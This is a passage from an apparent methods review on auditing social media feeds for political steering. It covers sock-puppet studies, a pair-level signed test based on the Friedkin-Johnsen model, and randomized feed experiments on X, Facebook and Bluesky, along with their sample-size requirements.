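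On the four-user network, the audit's result depends on how the auditor averages the scores. Under the policy that raises the average opinion, A reaches none of its one follower, B reaches two of two, C one of two and D one of one. Adding up followers gives two out of three on each side, which looks neutral. Averaging over authors gives 0.5 for the left and 0.75 for the right, which correctly suggests that the policy favors the right. Weighting by attention suggests the reverse, because the right loses twice as much attention. A platform could also make the author averages equal. If it hides half of A's posts from B and all of C's from D, each side has one author at 0.5 and one at 1, yet the average opinion rises to 0.578. The mirror policy produces the same scores but lowers the average opinion to 0.422.

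Auditors who rely on view counts can also easily find suppression that isn't there. Ibrahim and Girmay tracked 67 political TikTok accounts in April 2026 and recorded the views of 2,753 videos every hour. When they pooled the hourly readings, the two sides of the Israel/Palestine topic differed in reach with a p-value below 10^-140. When they reduced each account to a single number, the difference disappeared. Hourly readings of the same video are nearly identical, so the 173,050 readings carried only about as much information as 960 independent videos. They then assigned accounts to sides at random, so that no real difference could exist. The pooled method still found a difference 95 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the account-level method.

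That makes the account-level result more credible, but the result rules out only large effects. With 25 accounts on Israel/Palestine and 31 on Trump, Ibrahim and Girmay could rule out a gap in which accounts on one side had greater reach in about three out of four comparisons with accounts on the other, but could have missed a smaller one. They add that only the platform's logs could show whether a video had few views because it was demoted or because people didn't care to watch it.

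An auditor can also look at the neighbors of accounts with low visibility. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* modeled bans on Twitter as an epidemic among interacting users, to test whether this fit better than Twitter's explanation that the cases were bugs. Galeazzi and colleagues found almost no correlation between an account's score and the scores of those who interacted with it (0.13 at most). Clusters of hidden users may be evidence of a campaign against a community, but an auditor can't use them to distinguish the two opposite policies, because in both cases the hidden authors are the user at one end and the middle user, two places away.

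### Sock puppets with a political profile

Auditors can use sock puppet accounts to see what is in a feed, which view counts don't show. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with such accounts over 27 weeks of the campaign. Its preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), describes the procedure. A new account, located in New York, Texas or Georgia, first watched up to 400 videos favoring one party. It then spent six days watching whatever the For You page offered, ten videos at a time with an hour's pause between batches. As a baseline for each account, the researchers used an account from the same state and week that had been trained on the other party's videos, and they compared equal numbers of recommendations from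 the two.

Across more than 280,000 recommendations, Republican-seeded accounts received about 11.5 percent more content from their own side than Democratic-seeded accounts did from theirs. Democratic-seeded accounts received about 7.5 percent more content from the opposing side than Republican-seeded accounts did, most of it attacking Democrats. Both differences remained after adjusting for likes, views and other public engagement figures. Each difference means the accounts received more right-leaning content than they would have from a feed that treated the two parties symmetrically.

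The cause is less clear, because a ranker designed only to keep people watching could produce the same result if anti-Democratic videos held viewers' attention better. Public engagement figures only imperfectly control for what the model predicts about an individual viewer. OECD's *TikTok Algorithm Systematically Favored Republican Content During 2024 US Elections* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, describes the algorithm as having "systematically prioritized" pro-Republican content. That wording suggests a preference, but the experiments measured a difference in exposure. The political labels cover only the 22.8 percent of unique videos that had English transcripts, although Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar partisan mix in a sample of the others.

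On X, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 sock puppets for six weeks around the same election and collected 9.79 million tweets. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning media and politicians, thirty followed right-leaning ones, thirty followed a balanced mix and thirty followed nobody. The audit covered only tweets from accounts that the puppets didn't follow. Such tweets have no place in a chronological timeline, so Ye and colleagues used the balanced accounts as the baseline. If an author appears 5 times per thousand tweets in left-leaning timelines and 3 times in balanced ones, the amplification is (5 + 1)/(3 + 1) − 1, or 50 percent. (The counts give more weight to tweets near the top.)

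Both partisan groups saw more of their own side and less of the other. Among the 50 authors recommended most often to each group, the amplified ones gained an average of 37 percent in exposure in left-leaning timelines and 30 percent in right-leaning ones, and the reductions were about as large. The timelines of accounts that followed nobody leaned right by default. Right-leaning authors made up 30 percent of these accounts' exposure to the 20 most recommended authors, and left-leaning authors made up 13 percent.

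Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, used fewer accounts but a more direct baseline, each account's own chronological feed. During the 2022 US midterm elections, 18 sock puppets opened both their algorithmic and chronological feeds twice a day and saved the first 50 tweets of each, 90,544 in all. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the average author was 0.12 further right in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. This shift appeared in every group, though it was small next to the difference of 1.54 between accounts with left- and right-leaning networks. For left-leaning accounts, part of the shift may just reflect less election content in the algorithmic feed, 24.9 percent of tweets compared with 30.5 percent.

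Whether a sock puppet can tell the two opposite policies apart depends on how the platform implements them. If the platform hides particular authors from a fixed list of people, a new account isn't on the list and its feed shows nothing unusual. If the platform applies a general rule, such as demoting every author whose score is below the reader's, the rule affects sock puppets too. Suppose a sock puppet follows A and B, whose opinions are 0.185 and 0.370, and the platform places it halfway between them. Under this rule, its feed shows only B. Similarly, the feed of a sock puppet that follows C and D shows only D. The average opinion in each feed rises by about 0.09. If the rule instead demotes authors whose score is above the reader's, the average falls by the same amount.

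An auditor who labels authors only as left or right would miss this, because the first account sees only left-leaning authors in either case and the second sees only right-leaning ones. The design of Duskin and colleagues could detect it with a finer score, but theirs assigns −1 to anyone who directs more than 80 percent of their political retweets to left-leaning influencers, so A and B might well get the same score. A balanced account would be more revealing. If it followed all four users and the platform placed it at 0.5, the rule would remove the whole left half of its feed. Ye and colleagues report that their balanced accounts received a roughly even mix of recommendations, which is some evidence against a strong rule of this kind on X at that time.

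A language model can make sock puppets more lifelike. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), it decides how each account reacts to a video, given information about the video and a description of a topic and stance. The same method could give accounts graded opinions instead of party labels. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) adds a check that TikTok has learned an account's intended leaning, and drops accounts that still fail after retraining. Dropping them makes sense in a study of comments, but in an audit of the feed it could discard evidence of steering. If a platform withheld left-leaning videos from left-leaning users, the affected accounts would fail the check and be dropped.

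An audit's size also matters, because most of a feed isn't political. The two accounts in *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) both followed political accounts, but politics made up only about 10 percent of the German TikTok feed and 41 percent of the American Instagram one. *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) needed about 200 accounts, with varying interest in news and politics, and 217,064 unique videos. Platforms' efforts to block bots can also limit how much data an audit collects. Of the 567 TikTok runs that Ibrahim and colleagues started, 244 failed to meet the study's criteria, some because TikTok shut the accounts down, and tighter bot detection ended the data collection soon after the election.

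However realistic a sock puppet is, it has no opinion that can change and no friends who read its posts, so it has no leverage to measure in the FJ model. The alternative is what *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) calls a crowdsourcing audit, which replaces bots with human participants. Volunteers who share their feeds have real ties and can state their opinions, but they may not resemble the people a platform would want to steer.

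### The pair-level signed test

Having seen the misleading counts in their bounded-confidence simulations, Chen and Zaman propose auditing links instead of users. An auditor would compare how often a platform hides links that pull the reader's opinion up with how often it hides links that pull it down. Chen and Zaman don't specify a baseline feed or a statistical test, so the auditor has to supply both.

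For each reader i and author j, the auditor calculates the hidden attention h_ij, which is the attention j would have had from i in the baseline feed minus the attention j actually had. It is negative if the platform amplified the author. The auditor then sorts the pairs into downward and upward pulls by the sign of z_j − z_i. Let D be the share of baseline attention that the platform hid among the downward pulls, and U the same share among the upward pulls. If D is clearly larger than U, the policy favors higher opinions.

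The signed test treats all readers as equally important. To estimate the effect on the average opinion in the FJ model, the auditor can weight each pair by the reader's leverage, susceptibility and distance from the author:

estimated change = Σ c_i λ_i (z_i − z_j) h_ij.

This is the sensitivity formula again, applied to observed hiding, with the freed attention returning to the reader's own opinion. On the four-user network, the two measures give these results:

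| Policy | D (downward pulls hidden) | U (upward pulls hidden) | Estimated change | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide A from B, C from D | 75% | 0% | +0.065 | +0.095 |
| Hide D from C, B from A | 0% | 75% | −0.065 | −0.095 |
| Hide B and C from each other | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Hide all of A from B, half of B from A | 25% | 25% | +0.009 | +0.015 |

The signed test separates the two opposite policies completely. It misses the last policy in the table, where only B's greater leverage moves the average, but the weighted version detects that policy. An auditor won't know people's susceptibilities, but can assume a common value and check whether the conclusion holds for other values. Here it does, because B has more leverage than A for any common susceptibility above zero.

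In a ranked feed, other posts usually replace the hidden ones. If each reader's total attention stays the same, the auditor can compare the average opinion in the real feed with the average in the baseline feed, then multiply the difference by c_i λ_i. B's feed, for example, normally averages 0.407. If C's posts replace A's, it averages 0.630, and the contribution to the change is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.222 = 0.067. Duskin and colleagues made the first half of this comparison for their sock puppets. Feed averages are easier to collect than pair records, but they don't show which posts the platform removed, so an auditor who finds a shift can't use them to explain it.

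Reporting D and U separately for close, middling and distant pairs is better than combining them, because distant pairs matter most in the FJ model and not at all under bounded confidence. A policy like Chen and Zaman's, which acts only on authors within 0.1 of the reader, would be visible in the results for close pairs, but the many distant pairs would dilute its effect in a single total.

Treating pairs as independent is the same statistical error as treating hourly view counts as independent. If the platform demotes an author with 10,000 followers for everybody, that single decision produces 10,000 hidden pairs. The auditor should treat pairs that share an author or a reader as related, for instance by resampling whole authors and whole readers when estimating the margin of error.

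### Engagement ranking and false alarms

An ordinary engagement ranker hides many posts, including much political disagreement, but it can still pass the signed test. When left-leaning readers ignore right-leaning posts, the ranker stops showing them authors who would pull their opinions upward. The reverse happens for right-leaning readers, so the two effects can offset each other. The third policy in the table is the simplest case, since it cuts all contact between left and right without changing the average. One would expect such a ranker to produce the similar reductions that Ye and colleagues found in both partisan groups on X.

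The match need not be exact, because the two sides may differ in numbers or in tolerance. Suppose right-leaning readers follow left-leaning authors on 300 links, left-leaning readers follow right-leaning authors on 100, and the ranker hides a fifth of each. D and U are both 20 percent, so the platform passes. But it has removed 60 downward pulls and only 20 upward ones, so with similar gaps, attention and leverage, the average opinion in the FJ model will rise. Comparing D and U tests whether the platform treats the two directions alike, while the weighted total estimates the shift in opinion, which can be far from zero even if nobody is steering.

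Spam filtering can cause a false alarm in the signed test. Suppose 1,000 posts would pull readers left, 100 of them spam, and another 1,000 would pull readers right, 300 of them spam. A filter that removes 90 percent of spam and 2 percent of everything else hides 10.8 percent of the first group and 28.4 percent of the second. That looks like steering to the left, though the filter applies the same two removal rates to both groups.

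Duskin and colleagues found an imbalance of this sort. Tweets linking to low-quality sources made up 5.8 percent of the chronological feeds of right-leaning accounts and 0.7 percent of their algorithmic feeds. For left-leaning accounts, the figures were 0.7 and 0.1 percent. The ranking removed far more of these tweets from the feeds of right-leaning accounts, but mostly because it showed few external links of any kind. The share of low-quality sources among the remaining links hardly changed for right-leaning accounts and rose for left-leaning ones. The link penalty that Galeazzi and colleagues measured would have a similar effect wherever one side posts more links.

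The usual remedy is to compare similar posts, for example links with links. Ibrahim and Girmay recommend accounting for an author's audience size and a video's age, language and region before attributing differences in reach to stance. In their data, the median pro-Palestine account had an audience 3.6 times as large as the median pro-Israel one and posted mostly in Arabic. But an auditor should be wary of adjusting for the platform's own quality scores, because if someone slanted those scores, the adjustment would hide the bias. Ratings from politically balanced panels, which Mosleh used for news sites, are safer.

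A stricter comparison checks whether the same post reaches two of its author's followers, one slightly above the author on the opinion scale and the other equally far below. The post's quality, language and links are the same for both followers, so they can't explain why the platform shows it to only one. If, across many authors, the followers above miss such posts more often than the followers below, the platform is removing downward pulls. In the four-user network, the policy that raises the average shows C's posts to B but not to D, and the mirror policy shows B's posts to C but not to A.

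Equal distance also helps with engagement ranking, but only if interest in a post depends solely on how far away its author is, which may not be true. If committed partisans prefer authors more extreme than themselves, the ranker will hide moderate conservatives from committed conservatives and moderate liberals from committed liberals. These effects cancel when both sides behave alike, but if only conservatives have this preference, the platform will fail the test without intending to steer anyone. A failure therefore justifies asking for the ranking records but does not yet prove steering.

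### The choice of baseline

Every figure for hidden attention depends on the feed that the auditor treats as normal. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, define a baseline feed as what a user would see without filtering, such as Twitter's chronological timeline. They would require the filtered feed to contain similar information, and they show that a platform can meet this requirement without much loss of performance. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020) had already set out a general procedure for testing a platform against a given regulation, also based on a measure of similarity. On the four-user network, this kind of audit would flag both policies, but it would give them the same score if its similarity measure treats left and right alike. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022)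 comes closer to measuring effects on users, with a statistical audit of whether filtering harms what they learn and decide.

A chronological baseline has the advantage that the platform didn't design it to favor anyone. It still isn't neutral in effect, because an author who posts ten times a day gets ten times the space of one who posts once. It also leaves out accounts the reader doesn't follow. In Ye and colleagues' audit, such accounts supplied 56 to 62 percent of the tweets seen by the test accounts that followed anyone. Against this baseline, every recommended post counts as an addition and most followed authors look partly hidden.

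The balanced accounts that Ye and colleagues used solve that problem, but they can miss a tilt applied to every account. If X showed every account twice as many right-leaning authors, the timelines of partisan and balanced accounts would change together, and the amplification ratios would barely move. Comparing mirror-image accounts, as Ibrahim and colleagues did on TikTok, can detect such a tilt but assumes that the two parties supply comparable material. The researchers identified 75 Republican-aligned channels and 56 Democratic-aligned ones, and the leading Republican channels had higher median follower and like counts.

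An auditor with the platform's records could use the engagement ranking before any demotions as a baseline. This separates the effect of demotions from audience taste, which no outside method does, but it misses any slant inside the trained model. Since each baseline hides something different, it makes sense to report results against more than one. If a shift appears against the chronological feed but not against the undemoted ranking, it points to the model or its users. If it appears against both, the demotions need explaining.

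### Logs, stance scores and privacy

The pair-level test needs a record, for each reader, of the posts the ranker showed and the posts it considered but didn't show. Without the unshown posts, a pair can look hidden when the author posted nothing or the reader didn't open the app. The record also needs each post's position, because posts lower down get less attention. Ye and colleagues assumed that the top fifth of a timeline gets 70 percent of the attention. In a timeline of 500 tweets, this gives the hundredth tweet about 0.3 times the weight of the first. They took the 70 percent figure from research on TikTok and YouTube, so an auditor who has real viewing times should use those instead.

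A few thousand pairs can be enough. Suppose normal ranking hides 60 percent of posts in every group of pairs, and a steering policy then hides everything in a tenth of the downward pairs, raising the share of posts hidden in that group to 64 percent. An auditor who takes one post from each pair would need about 2,300 independent pairs of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is a tiny fraction of the links in Chen and Zaman's simulated election network.

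Errors in the stance scores are a bigger obstacle. The test uses only the order of reader and author on the scale, so it is unaffected by a scoring method that shifts or compresses everybody's opinion, but random errors can reverse that order. If each score has a standard error of 0.1, the auditor will get the order wrong about 10 percent of the time for a pair 0.185 apart, such as A and B, and 36 percent of the time for a pair 0.05 apart. With 36 percent of pairs in the wrong order, a true difference of 4 percentage points between D and U shrinks to about 1.1, and the auditor needs around thirteen times as many pairs to detect it. An auditor with noisy scores therefore tends to clear a platform that is steering, especially one that hides posts only when reader and author are close on the scale.

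Current classifiers have not been shown to order people this finely. Ibrahim and Girmay's labels matched an account's known side for 93.1 percent of the videos with a clear stance, which shows that the method can tell the two sides apart but not that it can rank two conservatives. Simple signals can be worse, as the hashtag "#trump" was among the six that Democratic-aligned TikTok channels used most often. Many readers post nothing, so the auditor has to estimate their opinions from whom they follow or what they click, or else ask them. Clicks are risky because people can click only on what the feed shows them. If a policy hides authors lower on the opinion scale from someone's feed, that person's clicks will drift upward even if their opinion doesn't. The auditor can avoid this problem by using estimates from before the period under audit.

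The data are also sensitive. A complete file would show whose posts each person reads and an estimate of that person's politics, and removing names may not protect people who follow an unusual set of accounts. Ibrahim and Girmay withheld the names of even public accounts because a table of stance and reach could help someone target the people in it. Galeazzi and colleagues anonymized accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers. The audit designed by Cen and colleagues avoids the problem by using no private user information, but an auditor can't determine the sign of a pull without the reader's opinion. One compromise is to run the calculation on the platform's computers and release only the totals of shown and hidden attention for upward and downward pulls, grouped by distance. These totals reveal little about any individual, but the auditor has to trust the logs and scores behind them.

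## Audits that randomise feeds and measure opinions

Estimating a change of opinion from an exposure audit requires a model such as Friedkin-Johnsen (FJ), but an experiment can measure the change directly. The auditor randomly assigns users to the platform's own feed or a comparison feed, surveys everyone before and after, and compares how opinions changed in the two groups. If the average opinion goes from 0.50 to 0.53 on the platform's feed and from 0.50 to 0.51 on the comparison feed, the platform's feed accounts for 0.02. The other 0.01 comes from whatever affected both groups, such as the news.

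To detect steering, the survey has to score opinions from left to right. Many feed experiments instead score how extreme people are, or how much they dislike the other party, because the researchers wanted to study polarization. Such scores can miss steering completely. If everyone moves 0.02 to the right, right-wing users become more extreme and left-wing users less extreme, so the average extremity stays the same when there are equal numbers on each side.

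### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment of this kind without help from X. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and the algorithmic For You feed. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which feed they normally used, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned one. The 4,965 people who finished spent an average of seven weeks on their assigned feed, between July and September.

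1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one, so the study was effectively two experiments, one testing the effect of switching the algorithm on and the other the effect of switching it off.

| | Chronological, stayed | Chronological, switched to algorithm | Algorithm, stayed | Algorithm, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
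| Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinion to the right on every political question in the table. The shift was 0.11 standard deviations for policy priorities such as inflation, immigration and crime, 0.08 for the Trump investigations and 0.12 for the war in Ukraine. An index of all these attitudes moved by 0.12 (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), which would take someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile. A combined measure of party identification and dislike of the other party did not move at all, so an audit that used only that measure would have found no shift.

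Eighty-five percent of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and correcting for the rest gave similar results. People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who did not (22.7 percent, compared with 20.9 percent), but Gauthier and colleagues checked that this difference could not explain the findings.

To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts were 20 percent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3 percent more common. Posts by political activists were 27 percent more common, and posts by news organizations were 58 percent less common.

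The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected. Under an FJ model in which everyone is equally susceptible, Democrats should have moved most, because the conservative share of political posts rose more for them (from 5.4 to 9.3 percent) than for Republicans and independents (from 52.4 to 54.2 percent), and conservative posts are further from their own views. Bounded confidence fits better, but so would an FJ model in which Democrats are less susceptible to the people who write conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample is too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups.

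The experiment also does not show that anyone at X meant to move opinion. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed, so a ranker built only to find popular posts might have produced the same tilt. Gauthier and colleagues note that earlier research found that the algorithm favored right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the company.

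### Why switching it off changed nothing

People who left the algorithmic feed for the chronological one did not move back to the left. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this mainly to the algorithm having already changed whom people followed. Users who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and a chronological feed shows the posts of everyone a user follows. After seven weeks, their chronological feeds contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, an increase of 60 percent.

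In the FJ model, opinions return to their old equilibrium once the platform restores the original influence weights, but here the weights never went back. For example, a reader with an innate opinion of 0.4 and a susceptibility of 0.5 settles at 0.425 when their chronological feed averages 0.45. The algorithm raises the feed's average to 0.55, and the reader moves to 0.475. If the reader meanwhile follows new accounts that raise the chronological feed's average to 0.53, switching the algorithm off lowers the opinion only to 0.465. An experiment that switched the algorithm on would measure an effect of 0.05, while one that switched it off would measure 0.01.

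The result is therefore consistent with the FJ model, but it doesn't confirm that opinions would return to what they were if the follow links did. People may also have adopted their new opinions as their own, which would look the same in the survey. Gauthier and colleagues never switched the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were older and better educated than the rest. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the two groups may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as a desire for control.

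An auditor can therefore find no effect in a holdout of long-time users even if the feed has moved their opinions a long way. New users would be better test subjects, as would people who have so far avoided the algorithm, but people who have avoided it are scarce because most platforms use it by default.

### The earlier experiments at Meta

The best-known experiments before this one found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Meta let academics run them on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. In another experiment, removing reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook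 users had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions (summarized by Princeton University, 2023).

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that most closely resembles a visibility policy. For three months, the researchers demoted everything posted by friends, pages and groups on a user's own political side. Among the 23,377 participants, such posts fell from 53.7 percent of the feed to 36.2 percent. Posts from the opposing side rose from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, and posts from politically mixed or neutral sources filled the rest of the freed space. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

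These results are weaker evidence against steering than they look. Guess and colleagues switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years, and X's users did not respond to that change either. The policy Nyhan and colleagues tested pushed left-wing users to the right and right-wing users to the left, so in the FJ model it could have moved everyone's opinion without moving the average. Their measures also recorded extremity and loyalty to one's own side, which a uniform shift in one direction would hardly change.

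Nyhan and colleagues offer their own explanations. Politics made up only about 7 percent of what the median user saw on Facebook, and Facebook is a small part of most people's information. Persuasion is hard, especially during a heated election. For ethical reasons, they also reduced like-minded posts instead of increasing them, and an increase might have had a larger effect.

A rough FJ calculation supports the point about Facebook's small share. If a left-wing user's own side is at 0.25, neutral sources at 0.5 and the other side at 0.75, the change in the mix raises the average opinion in the feed by 0.062. A user with a susceptibility of 0.5 then moves by 0.031, or 0.12 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.25. That is about the largest effect the experiment could have missed. If Facebook supplies only a tenth of what influences the user, the movement is 0.012 standard deviations,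 far too small for the experiment to detect.

### Feeds that researchers built themselves

Later experiments replaced the platform's ranking with one whose rules the researchers knew. William Brady and colleagues ran one on Bluesky, which lets anyone write a feed, and reported it in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). They recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans for the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election and gave each participant one of three feeds: posts ranked by predicted engagement, the newest posts first, or a "diversified extremity" ranking that demoted toxic posts and people who posted more than five times a day.

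According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), the engagement feed showed about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. The extremity of people's positions on six issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control, differed between the two feeds by less than half a point on a 100-point scale, and the difference was not significant. Because this scale measures extremity, it also provides little evidence about the direction in which opinions moved.

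The engagement feed did change users' impressions of what other people think. Its users rated toxic political posts as about 5 points less acceptable to others, on another 100-point scale, than users of the chronological feed did. If people adjust what they post to fit such impressions, a feed can change the opinions visible on a platform without first changing users' own opinions.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found a change in attitudes after only a week of reordering X users' feeds. Their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, later appeared in *Science* under another title. They used a browser extension that intercepted the For You feeds of 1,256 users and could reorder them within about three seconds. After a three-day baseline, for seven days it moved posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms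 down the feed for some users and up for others. Control groups kept their original order.

Feelings toward the other party, measured on a thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), warmed by 2.11 degrees when people saw fewer such posts and cooled by 2.48 degrees when they saw more. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between the parties. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling when they saw fewer of these posts, and more when they saw more, but those differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Nobody checked whether the change in warmth lasted beyond that survey. Afterwards, 74 percent of participants said they had noticed no impact on their experience, which suggests that users would be bad at noticing a similar policy run by a platform.

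The effect was smaller in a longer study. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used an extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, with 9,386 people over six months. Hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations on average. As part of that fall, the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.

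Experiments of this kind estimate a feed's effect relative to another feed, so they cannot show whether anyone intended to steer opinion. Brady and colleagues' engagement ranking promoted politics and outrage, although they knew it contained no instruction to promote either. If an auditor finds that a platform's feed moves opinion to the right, the cause could be a hidden rule, the audience's tastes or the supply of posts.

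### What individual randomization misses

All of these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals and compared those people with others on the same platform. In the FJ model, this comparison misses part of any steering, because people in the comparison group read authors whose opinions the policy has already shifted.

In the four-user network, the platform hides A's posts from B and hides C's posts from D, which raises the average opinion by 0.095. Suppose an auditor gives one user at a time an unfiltered feed and compares that user's opinion with what it would have been under the policy.

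| User whose feed the auditor restores | Opinion under the policy | Opinion with own feed restored | Measured effect | True shift caused by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0 | 0.042 |
| B | 0.455 | 0.385 | 0.070 | 0.084 |
| C | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0 | 0.067 |
| D | 1.000 | 0.825 | 0.175 | 0.185 |
| Average | 0.595 | | 0.061 | 0.095 |

The platform never touched the feeds of A and C, so restoring those feeds changes nothing, even though both users have moved to the right by reading B and D. The measured effects for B and D are also slightly too small, since both still read someone the policy has moved. The average measured effect is 0.061, so the experiment misses more than a third of the shift.

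A larger holdout doesn't solve the problem. If a coin toss decides whether each user gets a filtered or an unfiltered feed, the expected gap between the two groups is 0.062. If the platform filters nobody and the auditor applies the policy to one user at a time, as a browser extension does, the average effect is 0.063. Similarly, Stray and colleagues would expect larger effects if a platform adopted their rankings for everyone, partly because of network effects.

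The loss can be much worse than a third if the platform targets readers who influence many others. Suppose it hides moderate posts from a celebrity with a million readers, and this moves the celebrity's opinion by 0.1. If each reader gives the celebrity a tenth of their attention and has a susceptibility of 0.5, each reader's opinion moves by 0.005. An experiment on 5,000 ordinary users would miss this effect because both groups read the same celebrity, and the one person whose feed the platform altered is almost certainly not in the sample.

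### Randomizing groups of connected people

An audit can reduce this underestimate by giving the same feed to people who read each other. In the four-user network, restoring the feeds of A and B together, and then those of C and D together, gives measured effects of 0.035, 0.070, 0.048 and 0.175. Their average is 0.082, compared with 0.061 when feeds are restored one user at a time. This is still below the full shift of 0.095 because B and C read each other but are in different pairs. Restoring all four feeds at once recovers the full shift.

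On a real platform, an auditor would divide the network into clusters with many ties inside and few between them, then randomly assign whole clusters to different feeds. Less influence passes between large clusters, but there are fewer of them to compare. This design also requires control over every feed in a cluster, which a platform has but an outside researcher normally doesn't. A researcher recruiting through a polling firm would have to persuade whole groups of friends to take part.

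A saturation design also varies the share of people in each cluster who get the filtered feed. For example, an auditor could use many separate copies of the four-user network as clusters. The average opinion is 0.500 in copies where the platform filters nobody's feed and 0.595 in copies where it filters everybody's. In copies where a coin toss decides for each person, people with unfiltered feeds average 0.517 and people with filtered feeds average 0.579. An ordinary experiment would measure the gap of 0.062 between these two groups. The rise from 0.500 to 0.517 among people with unfiltered feeds is spillover, which the auditor can detect only by comparing them with people in copies where nobody's feed is filtered.

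### How many people an audit needs

Small shifts take large samples. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift δ at the usual 5 percent significance level, a comparison of two equal groups needs about

n = 15.7 σ² / δ²

people in each, where σ is the standard deviation of opinions. Halving the shift quadruples the sample. Take σ = 0.25 and a shift of 0.01. That sounds negligible, but if opinions were spread evenly along the scale it would carry 1 percent of people across the midpoint, enough to decide a close election.

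| Design | Shift the auditor can see | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| One survey, after the experiment | 0.010 | 9,800 |
| Surveys before and after | 0.010 | 3,500 |
| The same, with spillover hiding about a third of the shift | 0.0065 | 8,400 |
| Surveys before and after, whole clusters randomized | 0.010 | 7,000, in 140 clusters |

A survey before the experiment reduces the number of people the auditor needs, because most differences between people already exist when the experiment starts. If answers before and after have a correlation r, the auditor needs 1 − r² times as many people as without the first survey. The table assumes r = 0.8, which cuts the number by almost two thirds.

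Randomizing clusters reduces statistical power because people in the same cluster resemble each other, so each additional person surveyed adds less information. The sample must grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people surveyed per cluster and ρ is the share of the remaining variation that lies between clusters. With 50 people per cluster and ρ = 0.02, the factor is 1.98. Surveying more people in each cluster soon stops helping. Under these assumptions, an auditor needs at least 71 clusters in each group even if everyone in them answers, and a platform's network may not divide into that many without a lot of leakage.

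By this standard, the experiments so far are small. Judging from their confidence interval, Gauthier and colleagues had an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of about 0.12 standard deviations, or 0.03 on a scale with σ = 0.25. Their chance of detecting a shift half that size was less than one in three. Statistically significant estimates from small studies also tend to be too large, because smaller estimates do not reach significance, so the true effect on X may be somewhat below 0.12 standard deviations. Even the much larger Facebook study was designed to detect a change of 1.6 percentage points in vote choice among likely voters, and it would probably have missed a shift of 1 point.

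Asking about many issues creates the opposite risk. An auditor who tests ten unrelated questions at the 5 percent level has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Gauthier and colleagues dealt with this by combining all their questions on policy and current events into one index, which still showed a significant shift. But an index can dilute steering on a single issue, so an auditor who suspects steering on a particular issue should name it before the data come in.

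### Choosing the comparison feed

An experiment can measure only how one feed moves opinion relative to another. Three of these experiments, by Gauthier, Guess and Brady and their colleagues, compared an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, but a chronological feed isn't neutral. Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed showed people more political and untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, it also showed them less uncivil content and more from moderate friends. On X, 27 percent of the posts in the chronological feed came from news organizations, but only 11 percent in the algorithmic one. The shift to the right that Gauthier and colleagues measured could therefore come from seeing more conservative posts, seeing less news, or both.

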